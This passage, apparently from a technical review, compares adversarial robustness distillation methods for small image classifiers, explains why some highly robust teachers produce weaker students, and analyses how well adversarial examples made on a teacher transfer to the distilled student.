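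The student's 50.22% is higher than the teacher's own 44.46%, so the student can't simply have inherited its robustness. Most of that robustness was achievable without a robust teacher. Adversarial training alone gave 46.90%, and ARD with a teacher that scored zero under attack gave 44.61%. Replacing that teacher with a robust one added less than 6 points. The robust teacher, a ResNet-18, was also weak for its size. It was less robust than the much smaller MobileNetV2 that Goldblum and colleagues trained adversarially without a teacher.

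ARD took 41 hours on one graphics card, as long as adversarial training, while distillation on clean images took 5. A faster version of ARD uses each gradient calculation for both the attack and the weight update. It also took about 5 hours, but its best student was only 37.07% accurate under attack, no better than the best student distilled on clean images.

### Robust soft labels, adaptive search and gradient alignment

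Later methods mostly change how the attack in the training loop chooses the altered image, or what the student has to match there.

| Method | What the attack in training looks for | What the student matches |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | High loss on the true label | The true label |
| ARD | High loss on the true label | The teacher's output on the clean image |
| RSLAD | Distance from the teacher's output on the clean image | The teacher's output on the clean image |
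| AdaAD | Distance from the teacher's output on the same altered image | The teacher's output on the same altered image |
| KDIGA | No attack | The teacher's output and input gradient on the clean image |

Robust soft label adversarial distillation (RSLAD), introduced in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), replaces all true labels with the probabilities that a robust teacher gives to the clean image. The student learns to match these probabilities on both clean and altered images, and the attack used during training also relies on them. They might help because, unlike true labels, they contain information about how confident a robust network is and which other classes it treats as plausible. With a ResNet-18 student, changing only ARD's attack raised accuracy against AutoAttack from 49.70% to 50.35%, and changing only its loss raised it to 49.94%.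 Making both changes raised it to 51.49%.

Adaptive adversarial distillation, or AdaAD, runs the teacher on the altered image too. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, argue that a fixed target forces the student to give the same answer for every alteration within the budget, which makes it too smooth and lowers its clean accuracy. Suppose the teacher is 90% sure of the right label on a clean image but 60% sure on an altered version near the edge of the budget. On the altered version, RSLAD pushes the student towards 90%, while AdaAD pushes it towards 60%. Each step of AdaAD's attack takes more computation because it needs gradients from the large teacher as well as the student.

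Because AdaAD's target changes with the altered image, training can also use larger perturbations. When Huang and colleagues raised the training budget from 8/255 to 32/255 but still tested at 8/255, the AdaAD student's accuracy against AutoAttack rose from 50.06% to 52.86%, slightly above its teacher's 51.79%. The methods with fixed targets dropped below 40%. Goldblum and colleagues had already tried using the teacher's output on the altered image as the target, which lowered both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. But their attack still used the true label, so AdaAD's gain probably depends on changing the attack and the target together.

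Knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment, or KDIGA, adds a penalty when the two networks' gradients with respect to the pixels differ:

$$\left\lVert \nabla_x L_{\text{student}}(x,y) - \nabla_x L_{\text{teacher}}(x,y) \right\rVert_2$$

If two networks have the same output and the same gradient at an image, and both are close to linear around it, their outputs stay close throughout the neighbourhood. In *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021) prove that the student is then at least as robust as its teacher if it matches the teacher perfectly and both networks are exactly linear within the perturbation budget. Real students meet neither condition. In their CIFAR-10 test, a MobileNetV2 student had 5.97% accuracy under PGD after ordinary distillation, 17.81% with KDIGA, 20.73% with ARD and 27.50% with the two combined.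 KDIGA alone gave the highest clean accuracy of the four, 93.03%.

KDIGA nearly matches ARD in those figures, but Shao and colleagues gave the true labels half the weight in every loss to keep clean accuracy high. ARD does far better without the labels, reaching 50% in the original experiments. KDIGA has the advantage of needing no adversarial examples, which matters on a large dataset. ARD did not converge in Shao and colleagues' ImageNet setting. A ResNet-18 student trained with KDIGA kept 31.9% accuracy against AutoAttack at a budget slightly below 1/255, compared with 42.5% for its robust teacher. At about 2.5/255 the student kept 3.9% and the teacher 30.0%. A student would lose accuracy in this way as the budget grows if its gradients matched the teacher's only at the clean image.

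Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, found that matching gradients directly did not work well, and matched differences in output instead. For a network $f$ that is close to linear within the budget,

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x-\delta) \approx 2\,\delta^{\top}\nabla_x f(x)$$

so a student that reproduces the teacher's difference also reproduces its gradient in the direction of the attack. Adversarial training makes networks nearly linear at this scale. At 8/255, the part of the output that the linear approximation missed was between 1% and 2% for three robust teachers. Adding this term to AdaAD and a close variant of it raised the best accuracy against AutoAttack from 52.88% to 54.02% on CIFAR-10.

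The reported gain on CIFAR-100 was larger, from 28.06% to 30.32%. However, in most rows of those results, the PGD score is exactly 4.00 points below the single-step score. Such a constant gap is very unlikely to occur by chance across so many networks, so somebody should repeat the experiment before relying on these results.

### The October 2026 comparison

Li and colleagues compared most of these methods with their own, collaboratively guided adversarial robust distillation (CGARD). CGARD is based on the idea that a teacher may give poor guidance on an image altered to confuse the student. It therefore alters two copies of each image at once, both within the budget, to increase the difference between the student's output on one and the teacher's output on the other.

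The teacher must also be at least as confident in the true label on its favourable version as on the clean image. If a step breaks this rule, the version goes back to the clean image. The student then learns to match its output on its own altered version to two targets: the teacher's output on that same version (weight 0.7) and the teacher's output on the favourable version (weight 0.3). With only one of these targets, accuracy against AutoAttack fell from 52.46% to about 51.8%. Finding the two versions one after the other, instead of together, gave 51.01%.

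These are the results for ResNet-18 students. The teacher is a WideResNet that Li and colleagues made robust with squeeze training.

| Network | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 84.75% | 57.83% | 54.33% | 59.40% | 33.71% | 29.19% |
| No defence | 95.28% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 77.72% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
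| Standard adversarial training | 82.50% | 51.53% | 48.04% | 57.52% | 28.50% | 24.68% |
| TRADES | 82.78% | 50.83% | 47.63% | 56.32% | 26.95% | 22.69% |
| Squeeze training | 83.43% | 53.72% | 50.01% | 55.75% | 30.92% | 26.04% |
| ARD | 83.29% | 53.65% | 50.01% | 58.44% | 31.54% | 26.42% |
| RSLAD | 82.98% | 55.61% | 51.49% | 56.55% | 32.85% | 28.00% |
| AdaAD | 84.28% | 56.17% | 52.02% | 58.91% | 32.57% | 27.80% |
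| CGARD | 82.96% | 56.47% | 52.46% | 56.93% | 33.28% | 28.49% |

CGARD has the highest accuracy under both attacks, but against AutoAttack it leads the next best student by less than half a percentage point on each dataset. On CIFAR-10 the lead is 44 images out of 10,000, and the paper reports one figure per method, with no spread over training runs. AdaAD also classified 132 more clean images correctly than CGARD. The ranking of the newest methods is therefore much less certain than the difference between all of them and the undefended network.

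In *CARD*, also from October 2026, Li and colleagues try to improve the teacher instead. They distil a student, freeze it, and then train the teacher further on altered images where the two networks disagree most, to match the student's output on the clean versions. The refined teacher then trains the same student again. Because the student is the weaker network, it could easily pass its errors to the teacher. To reduce that risk when training the teacher on clean images, the method first alters the student's copy of each image so that the student classifies it more accurately. The extra round made students more robust in most of the settings tested and generally preserved their clean accuracy.

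### How much comes from the teacher

The fairest control is again a network of the student's size trained with squeeze training and no teacher. Li and colleagues ran this control for both ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2. The undefended networks scored 0.00%, so the control's whole score comes from adversarial training.

| Student and dataset | Gain from adversarial training | Further gain from the teacher | Share of the gap to the teacher closed |
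|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 50.01 points | 2.45 points | 57% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 47.12 points | 3.74 points | 52% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 26.04 points | 2.45 points | 78% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 24.64 points | 3.02 points | 66% |

The teacher accounts for between 5% and 11% of each student's accuracy against AutoAttack, and adversarial training accounts for the rest. The teacher's contribution is still worthwhile because it closes more than half of the gap between the small network and the teacher. This gain comes from the newest method. ARD's ResNet-18 student did no better against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 than the network that used squeeze training alone, and ARD's largest advantage in the four settings was 1.55 points.

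Zi and colleagues separated the two effects differently, by changing only the soft labels in RSLAD. With a robust teacher's probabilities, the ResNet-18 student had 51.49% accuracy against AutoAttack. With smoothed labels, which move a fixed amount of probability from the right class to the others and need no teacher, it had 47.88%. With a non-robust teacher's probabilities, it had only 42.87%. In this test, the robust teacher raised accuracy by 3.6 points over smoothed labels, and the non-robust teacher lowered it by 5.0 points.

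Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, describe adversarial training as the source of robustness and distillation as a way of transferring it. The clean-image experiments also fit this description. The student with 38.21% accuracy had no adversarial training, but its teacher did, and the student of the ordinary teacher scored zero.

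### What AutoAttack takes off a PGD score

AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 5.5 points more than PGD did for every defended network in Li and colleagues' comparison. The extra loss matters more on CIFAR-100, where scores are lower. CGARD's ResNet-18 student scored 33.28% there under PGD and 28.49% under AutoAttack, a drop of about a seventh.

The drop was about the same with or without distillation. On CIFAR-10, the teacher lost 3.50 points, the ResNet-18 with squeeze training lost 3.71 and the CGARD student lost 4.01. If distillation were masking gradients, distilled students should have lost far more than the other models when the attack changed. The CGARD student's accuracy was also higher under transfer attacks, at about 66%, than under any direct attack.

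A drop of 4 points is still larger than the teacher's whole contribution, so a comparison that relies on PGD can give the wrong answer about whether distillation helped. *DARD* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a teacher, using ARD, and without one, using adversarial training. ARD led by 50.71% to 49.68% under PGD, but adversarial training led by 46.63% to 45.78% under AutoAttack.

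### Why the studies disagree

Li and colleagues reproduced all the baselines themselves. This keeps the conditions similar, but each rival method's score then depends on how well they tuned it. The same methods have scored quite differently elsewhere. These are the AutoAttack results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in five studies.

| Study | Adversarial training | ARD | RSLAD | AdaAD | ARD's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
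| Zi and colleagues | 45.83% | 49.19% | 51.49% | not tested | 3.36 points |
| Huang and colleagues | 47.69% | 48.07% | 48.66% | 51.37% | 0.38 points |
| Lee and colleagues | 41.12% | 49.49% | 52.13% | 52.79% | 8.37 points |
| Zou and colleagues | 46.63% | 45.78% | not tested | not tested | −0.85 points |
| Li and colleagues | 48.04% | 50.01% | 51.49% | 52.02% | 1.97 points |

The teachers differ between studies, which explains some of the variation among distilled students but not the variation in the first column, where the networks have no teacher and the scores still range over 7 points. The apparent benefit of ARD depends heavily on which of these networks is the baseline. If Lee and colleagues had compared their ARD student with Li and colleagues' adversarially trained network, its gain would have been 1.45 points instead of 8.37.

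The measured benefit of a robust teacher depends partly on when training stops, because adversarially trained networks often become less robust late in training. Zi and colleagues report results for both the best and the last version of each network. From best to last, adversarial training lost 2.19 points against AutoAttack and RSLAD lost 0.17. Testing only the last version would therefore add about 2 points to the teacher's apparent benefit, although stopping adversarial training earlier would gain those points without a teacher.

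### The limits of a small student

The student's size still matters when the teacher is robust. Takahashi and colleagues distilled a WideResNet with 46 million parameters into networks of four sizes, using a method that matches the teacher's internal features as well as its outputs.

| Student's parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 78.87% | 44.29% |
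| 5 million | 81.91% | 48.82% |
| 11 million | 83.62% | 51.78% |
| 21 million | 83.93% | 53.52% |

A student with about 2% of its teacher's parameters classified 44% of images correctly under AutoAttack, while an undefended network classifies none correctly. The CGARD version of MobileNetV2 kept 50.86% accuracy with only about 2.3 million parameters, so parameter count isn't the only thing that matters.

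Robust students also have much lower clean accuracy than undefended ones. The CGARD ResNet-18's clean accuracy was 12 points below the undefended ResNet-18's on CIFAR-10 and 21 points below on CIFAR-100. Robust teachers have the same weakness, so copying them more closely can't remove it. Takahashi and colleagues added an ordinary teacher for the clean images, which raised the student's clean accuracy from 83.25% to 84.08% and left its accuracy against AutoAttack almost unchanged.

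Picking the most robust teacher available is also not enough to make a student robust. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* classes a teacher with 73.71% accuracy against AutoAttack as bad and one with 56.94% as good. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) tests several robust teachers that pass on little of their robustness through existing methods.

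## Why can a more robust teacher produce a weaker student?

Some very robust teachers leave a student less robust than it would have been without a teacher. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (December 2025), Lee and Chung distilled each of 15 robust CIFAR-10 teachers from the RobustBench leaderboard into a ResNet-18 student and tested the students with AutoAttack. The students trained with RSLAD, which replaces the true labels with a robust teacher's probabilities. The table shows four of the teachers, each named after the first author of its paper.

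| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher's accuracy against AutoAttack | Student's accuracy against AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson | 366 million | 73.71% | 44.07% |
| Rebuffi | 267 million | 64.20% | 50.94% |
| Gowal | 36 million | 63.38% | 41.08% |
| Chen | 46 million | 56.94% | 52.21% |

The same network reached 46.46% robust accuracy when trained with TRADES, which uses no teacher. The student of the Bartoldson teacher, the most robust of the 15 teachers, scored about 2 points lower, and the Gowal teacher's student scored about 5 points lower. The Chen teacher was 17 points less robust than the Bartoldson teacher, but its student was 8 points more robust. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because the Bartoldson student's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.34 points over three training runs.

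Across all 15 teachers, the correlation between the teacher's accuracy and the student's is about −0.2. All of them scored above 55%, so this doesn't contradict the earlier finding that a robust teacher is better than an undefended one. But once a teacher is reasonably robust, its score barely predicts how robust its student will be.

### Is the teacher too large for the student?

Zi and colleagues had seen a milder version of this in 2021, when they distilled six teachers of increasing size into a ResNet-18.

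| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy against AutoAttack | Student's accuracy against AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 49.23% | 50.75% |
| ResNet-34 | 50.46% | 50.64% |
| ResNet-50 | 50.47% | 50.80% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 53.08% | 51.49% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 56.86% | 50.49% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 57.20% | 50.27% |

They called the decline at the bottom of the table robust saturation and attributed it to a capacity gap. On this view, a large teacher computes a function too complex for a small student to copy, so a moderately large teacher works best.

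The evidence for this is weak. The best and worst students are only 1.2 points apart, and each has only one reported result. The two largest teachers also came from another research group, while Zi and colleagues trained the other four with TRADES. The largest teachers therefore differed from the rest in both size and training method, and either could have caused the decline.

The 15 teachers in Lee and Chung's study allow a better test, because several have the same architecture. Four are WideResNet-28-10 networks with 36 million parameters, and their RSLAD students range from 41.08% to 49.56%. Another teacher is a ResNet-18, the same architecture as the student, so there is no capacity gap. Its student scored 45.33%, while the student of the Rebuffi teacher, a network 24 times larger, scored 50.94%.

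Teachers of the same size can also affect the student differently. Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022), in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, used ResNet-18 for both teacher and student and stopped the teacher's training at different points. The student was most robust when the teacher had stopped early, although its clean accuracy was lower. They suggest that a teacher memorises individual images late in training, and that an early-stopped teacher is less confident and so gives the student more information about the other classes.

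Lee and Chung ran a similar experiment in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (ICML 2026). They trained one ResNet-18 for 200 epochs and took two teachers from that run, one from the epoch where accuracy under attack peaked and one from the end. The earlier teacher reduced the decline in robustness late in the student's training, and the later one made it worse. The experiment changed only how long the teacher trained, so a capacity gap can't explain the result.

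### Adversarial examples that transfer from student to teacher

Lee and Chung looked instead at how the teacher responds to adversarial examples made against the student. This reverses the usual transfer attack. As before, $p(x)$ is the teacher's output on image $x$ and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Write $\delta_S$ for the perturbation that an attack finds on the student and $\delta_T$ for the one it finds on the teacher. An image counts as a transferable adversarial sample if

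$$D\big(p(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,p(x)\big) \ \ge\ D\big(p(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,p(x+\delta_T)\big)$$

In words, the teacher's output on the student's example must be at least as close to its output under its own attack as to its output on the clean image. Suppose a teacher gives these probabilities for a picture of a cat:

| Image given to the teacher | Cat | Dog | Divergence from clean output | Divergence from output under own attack | Transferable? |
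|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 10% | | | |
| Altered to attack the teacher | 60% | 40% | | | |
| Altered to attack student A | 70% | 30% | 0.154 | 0.022 | Yes |
| Altered to attack student B | 85% | 15% | 0.012 | 0.149 | No |

The teacher classifies all four versions correctly. An example can therefore count as "effective" against the teacher without fooling it, if it makes the teacher unsure in roughly the way a direct attack would. Only 19.9% of the training images met this criterion for the Bartoldson teacher. In a separate check, that teacher classified 98.7% of the training images correctly after an attack on its student.

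The share of transferable samples was 0.199 for the Bartoldson teacher and 0.981 for the Chen teacher. Across the 15 teachers, this share has a correlation of about 0.90 with the student's accuracy against AutoAttack, so it predicts that accuracy far better than the teacher's own robustness does. The prediction is still imperfect, since two teachers with nearly equal shares, 0.42 and 0.44, had students whose accuracy differed by 2.5 points.

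This evidence is correlational, and the share depends on the student as well as the teacher. Lee and Chung computed it with students that the teachers had already taught, so a low share could partly result from poor distillation. The share also can't be computed until somebody has trained a student, and by then attacking that student directly would be more informative.

### From overconfident labels to robust overfitting

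Teachers with few transferable samples tend to be very confident on the student's adversarial examples. The usual measure of this is the entropy of the output,

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

which is zero when one label gets all the probability and about 2.30 when ten labels share it equally. The Bartoldson and Gowal teachers gave low-entropy outputs on most of these images. The soft labels they supplied were therefore close to ordinary true labels, and most of the benefit of having a teacher was lost.

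Lee and Chung connect this confidence to an unstable student. To measure the instability, they split the training set in half, distilled a student on each half and attacked both students on the same test images. Adversarial variance is the average divergence between each student's probabilities under attack, $\hat{y}$, and the normalised geometric mean of the students' probabilities, $\bar{y}$:

$$\text{AVar} = \mathbb{E}\left[D(\bar{y}\,\|\,\hat{y})\right]$$

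A high value means the student's behaviour under attack depends heavily on which images it happened to train on. Splitting the data into more parts raised the values but did not change the ranking of the four teachers.

| Teacher | Transferable share | Adversarial variance | Robust overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 0.981 | 0.006 | 0.15 points |
| Rebuffi | 0.677 | 0.027 | 0.20 points |
| Bartoldson | 0.199 | 0.083 | 5.44 points |
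| Gowal | 0.149 | 0.306 | 7.01 points |

The last column shows robust overfitting, which is the drop in test accuracy under attack from its peak to the end of training. Accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising during this time. The peak usually came between epochs 100 and 110 of 200, just after a cut in the learning rate.

Clean accuracy can't reveal this problem. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training classified 10.2% of the test images correctly under attack at its peak but incorrectly by the end of training. Only 3.3% changed from incorrect to correct. The final network still classified more than 95% of the images in the first group correctly when they were clean, but almost none when they were attacked at the full budget of 8/255.

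The table shows only that the three measures move together. To test whether confident labels cause the instability, Lee and Chung mixed increasing amounts of the true label into the Rebuffi teacher's outputs. Adversarial variance rose steadily with the share of true label, and robust overfitting also grew. The teacher and the images stayed the same, so this is good evidence that overconfident labels harm the student. Softening a bad teacher's labels would be a useful test in the other direction.

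In a second, less convincing intervention, Lee and Chung distilled the Bartoldson teacher for 90 epochs on all the data and then continued on only part of it.

| Training images after epoch 90 | Number | Student's accuracy against AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 44.42% |
| Non-transferable only | 45,161 | 43.05% |
| Transferable only | 4,839 | 44.00% |

The transferable images worked better than nine times as many non-transferable images, which suggests that they are more useful for training. But removing the non-transferable images did not raise accuracy above 44.42%, as it should have if they were the main cause of the damage. Lee and Chung attribute this to the small number of images left. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as how hard the images are to classify.

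### Reweighting the training images

Their remedy, sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation (SAAD), keeps every image but gives more weight to those that seem transferable. Checking the criterion exactly would mean attacking the large teacher on every image, so SAAD uses the entropy of the teacher's output on the student's example instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAAD}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H\big(p(x_i+\delta_{S,i})\big)\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{AD}}(x_i)$$

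Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{AD}}$ is the loss of an existing distillation method, in this case AdaAD with indirect gradient matching. An image on which the teacher's output entropy stays low gets a weight near zero. Entropy is a rough substitute for the exact criterion. Given one transferable and one non-transferable image, it ranks them correctly about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

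SAAD gave the highest accuracy against AutoAttack with every overconfident teacher tested. The best earlier distillation method in every row below is AdaAD with indirect gradient matching.

| Student, dataset and teacher | TRADES, no teacher | Best earlier distillation | SAAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, Bartoldson | 46.46% | 44.94% | 50.34% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, Gowal | 46.46% | 44.76% | 50.35% |
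| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10, Bartoldson | 46.50% | 43.57% | 49.88% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10, Gowal | 46.50% | 44.83% | 48.29% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, Wang | 22.32% | 24.81% | 27.58% |
| PreActResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet, Wang | 13.33% | 22.52% | 23.42% |

Part of SAAD's gain comes from averaging the student's parameters over the later epochs of training, a known way to reduce robust overfitting, rather than from its weighting. When Lee and Chung added this averaging to the best earlier method, with the Gowal teacher and a ResNet-18 student, its accuracy rose from 44.76% to 48.18%. The remaining 2.17 points of SAAD's 5.59-point gain are a fairer estimate of what the rest of the method contributes.

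The student was also robust to attacks that don't use its gradients. With the Gowal teacher, it kept 58.6% accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 52.0% for the best earlier method.

SAAD weights examples in the opposite way to an earlier scheme. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, found that a teacher's accuracy on its student's adversarial examples fell as training went on, and concluded that the teacher was becoming unreliable. Their method gives the teacher more influence when it assigns a higher probability to the true label on the student's adversarial example. When that probability is low, the student relies more on its own output for the clean image. An image for which the teacher assigns 99% probability to the right label would count heavily under their scheme but hardly at all under SAAD.

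Zhu and colleagues worried about teachers that are wrong, whereas Lee and Chung value teachers that are unsure but usually right. Errors seem to be a minor problem for the Bartoldson and Gowal teachers. Both were right at least 94% of the time even on the 20% of images where they were least certain, and correcting their mistakes changed SAAD's result only from 50.35% to 50.07%. In the same comparison, Zhu and colleagues' method did no better than ARD with either teacher.

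A better teacher helped more than SAAD did. With a larger version of the Chen teacher, the best earlier method reached 52.55% and SAAD reached 52.69%, both more than 2 points above SAAD's results with the Bartoldson and Gowal teachers. SAAD is therefore most useful when the teacher is already fixed, for example because a supplier provides only one.

### Images that a small student cannot learn

None of this explains why a confident teacher would harm a student when nearly all its confident answers are correct. Lee and Chung (2026) trace the harm to one group of training images. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random seeds each. Two of the methods had no teacher, and the other four distilled from different teachers. They then took each network at its peak and attacked every training image with 10 steps of PGD. All 60 networks got the same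 5,217 images wrong, about a tenth of the training set, and the same 21,899 right.

Lee and Chung call the first group robustly unlearnable, but whether an image is unlearnable depends on the network. The same procedure found 8,979 such images for the smaller MobileNetV2 and 1,697 for a WideResNet-28-10. A large teacher can therefore be confident and right about images that its student can't learn to classify under attack. Capacity is part of the explanation, but the student's robustness depends on how the teacher behaves on these images, not on the teacher's size alone.

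The number of unlearnable images also depends on the perturbation budget, and so does the difference between a good teacher and a bad one.

| Budget | Unlearnable images, ResNet-18 | Chen student, accuracy under attack | Gowal student, accuracy under attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 80.18% | 79.46% | 0.72 points |
| 4/255 | 642 | 72.03% | 65.47% | 6.56 points |
| 6/255 | 2,518 | 63.37% | 52.34% | 11.03 points |
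| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.47% | 41.85% | 13.62 points |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 48.11% | 35.31% | 12.80 points |

The choice of teacher hardly matters when almost no images are unlearnable. But a larger perturbation budget makes the whole task harder, so this pattern alone can't show that the unlearnable images cause the difference.

Two interventions provide stronger evidence. In one, Lee and Chung built training sets from the learnable images and replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. Robust overfitting increased with the percentage of unlearnable images under ordinary adversarial training and with the Gowal teacher. With the Chen teacher, test accuracy under attack stayed stable even at 20%, and accuracy on attacked training images stayed below 100%, which suggests that the student was not fitting the unlearnable images.

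In the other, they shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and trained a ResNet-18 without a teacher. It still reached nearly 100% accuracy on those images under attack, and its test accuracy throughout training was almost the same as with the correct labels. Shuffling the same number of learnable labels did serious damage. By the end of training, the network was evidently memorising the unlearnable images, since it learned nothing more useful from their true labels than from random ones.

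### The two-layer theory

Lee and Chung then prove that this can happen in a simplified model with two classes. The student is a two-layer network with a cubic activation function. Each input consists of several patches. One patch contains a feature that reveals the label, and the others contain random noise. Most training inputs have a feature that the student can learn. A few have a different feature, and the model constrains the student's weights so that they can't respond to it.

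Both teachers in the model are confident and correct on the learnable inputs. On the unlearnable ones, the good teacher gives each label a probability of 50%. The bad teacher, which is bad only at teaching this student, can use the second feature, so it is confident and correct there too.

Let $s$ be the student's score for the true label and $t$ the teacher's, and let $\sigma$ be the function that turns a score into a probability. The gradient of the distillation loss with respect to the student's score is

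$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s} = \sigma(s) - \sigma(t)$$

On an unlearnable input, the student starts with a probability of about 50%. With the good teacher, the gradient is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the input doesn't change the student. With the bad teacher, it is about 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so training keeps pushing the student's score up. The student can't use the feature, so it memorises the input's noise, which is the only other thing that distinguishes it.

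The student learns the learnable feature with either teacher, and with the good teacher its error under attack on new learnable inputs approaches zero. If the teacher is bad, an attacker can add the memorised noise pattern to a new input and overpower the learned feature, which raises the error to at least about 50%. Ordinary adversarial training fails in the same way, because a true label puts as much probability on one class as the bad teacher does. A handful of unlearnable training inputs is enough to cause this failure.

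The proof depends on the strong assumptions that the student cannot detect the second feature and that the attacks during training change only the patch with the feature. It also requires each patch to have a dimension of at least roughly the square of the number of training inputs. CIFAR-10 is far from meeting this condition, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each. The paper's simulation didn't meet it either, with 200 inputs and a dimension of 100, yet it showed the same contrast between the teachers. The mechanism may therefore work under weaker assumptions than the proof requires. The evidence that it operates in a real ResNet-18 comes mainly from the experiments with replaced images and shuffled labels.

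### Choosing a teacher

If this account is right, a good teacher should be unsure about the images that its student can't learn. Lee and Chung turn this into a selection rule that doesn't require distilling a student from every candidate:

1. Train one network with the student's architecture by ordinary adversarial training, and keep the version with the highest accuracy under attack.
2. Attack the training images with PGD on that network and collect the ones it gets wrong.
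3. Run each candidate teacher on these adversarial images and average the entropy of its outputs.
4. Choose the teacher with the highest average.

Across 19 CIFAR-10 teachers, the rule's correlation with the student's accuracy under attack was above 0.9, whether the network in the first step trained with standard adversarial training or with TRADES. The Chen teacher had an entropy of 1.91, Rebuffi 1.58, Bartoldson 0.87 and Gowal 0.20, and their students ranked in the same order by accuracy.

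The evidence for the rule is correlational, and the 19 teachers are not independent. Several came from the same research groups, including two versions of the Chen teacher. All 19 were also more robust than a ResNet-18 can become through ordinary adversarial training. The rule needs that restriction because a network that gave every label a probability of 10% on every image would have the highest possible entropy but teach the student nothing.

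The choice of teacher matters less if training stops at the right time. Lee and Chung compared a teacher with an entropy of 0.06 and one with an entropy of 1.88, using five distillation methods. At the end of training, the higher-entropy teacher's students were 12.5 points more accurate on average under 20 steps of PGD. The difference was 5.8 points when the students were at their peaks. Early stopping would have removed more than half of the lower-entropy teacher's disadvantage, though it requires a separate set of attacked images to find the peak.

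No independent group seems to have replicated either of Lee and Chung's papers. The closest outside support is Maroto and colleagues' earlier finding that early-stopped teachers, which they expected to be less confident, produce more robust students. Lee and Chung worked only with small images and say that larger datasets such as ImageNet need further study. For now, the entropy rule is a reasonable way to shortlist teachers, but anyone who uses it should still attack the finished student directly.

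## How well do attacks made on the teacher work on an image student?

An attacker who has only the teacher has to rely on the teacher's adversarial examples to fool the finished student too. How often they do depends largely on whether the two networks' gradients have the same signs.

### One step along the wrong gradient

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the student's loss with respect to pixel $i$, and $h_i$ the gradient of the teacher's loss. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the student's loss rises by about $\sum_i \delta_i g_i$. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the full budget $\varepsilon$. In a direct attack it follows the signs of $g$, so the loss rises by

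$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} \approx \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

In a transfer attack it follows the signs of $h$. A pixel on which the two signs agree still adds $\varepsilon|g_i|$ to the student's loss, but a pixel on which they disagree subtracts the same amount. Call $\sum_i |g_i|$ the student's gradient mass, and let $m$ be the share of that mass on pixels where the signs disagree. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{transfer}} \approx \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\operatorname{sign}(h_i) = (1-2m)\,\Delta_{\text{direct}}$$

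If the signs agree on 70% of the mass, $m$ is 0.3 and the transfer attack has 40% of the direct attack's effect. At 50% agreement it has no effect, and below that the teacher's perturbation lowers the student's loss.

Sign disagreements matter more on pixels where the student's gradient is large. Suppose the student's gradients on four pixels are 6, −2, 1 and −1, and the teacher's gradients differ in sign on the last two. The networks disagree on half of the pixels, but those pixels account for only 20% of the student's total absolute gradient, so the transfer attack has 60% of the effect of a direct attack on the student.

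Distillation trains the student to match the teacher's outputs, but two networks can give the same output on every training image and still have gradients with different signs. Suppose two neighbouring pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, always have the same value in the training images. A teacher that scores the true label as $3x_1 - x_2$ and a student that scores it as $-x_1 + 3x_2$ then agree on every training image. An attack on the teacher reduces $x_1$ by $\varepsilon$ and raises $x_2$ by $\varepsilon$, which lowers the teacher's score by $4\varepsilon$ but raises the student's by $4\varepsilon$.

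*Understanding Robustness in Teacher-Student Setting* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for two-layer networks, if the training inputs fill only part of the input space, training lines up the student's neurons with the teacher's inside that part. Outside it, the student's weights depend on factors such as their random starting values and can be very different from the teacher's. The teacher in this theory is an ideal source of true labels with no adversarial examples of its own, so the proof doesn't apply directly to ordinary distillation. But real photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images, so the same thing could easily happen when an image network is distilled.

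Adversarial distillation should reduce the disagreement, because it also trains the student on altered images. But the more closely a student copies its teacher's behaviour around each image, the better the teacher works as a surrogate for attacking the student.

### Where the linear estimate fails

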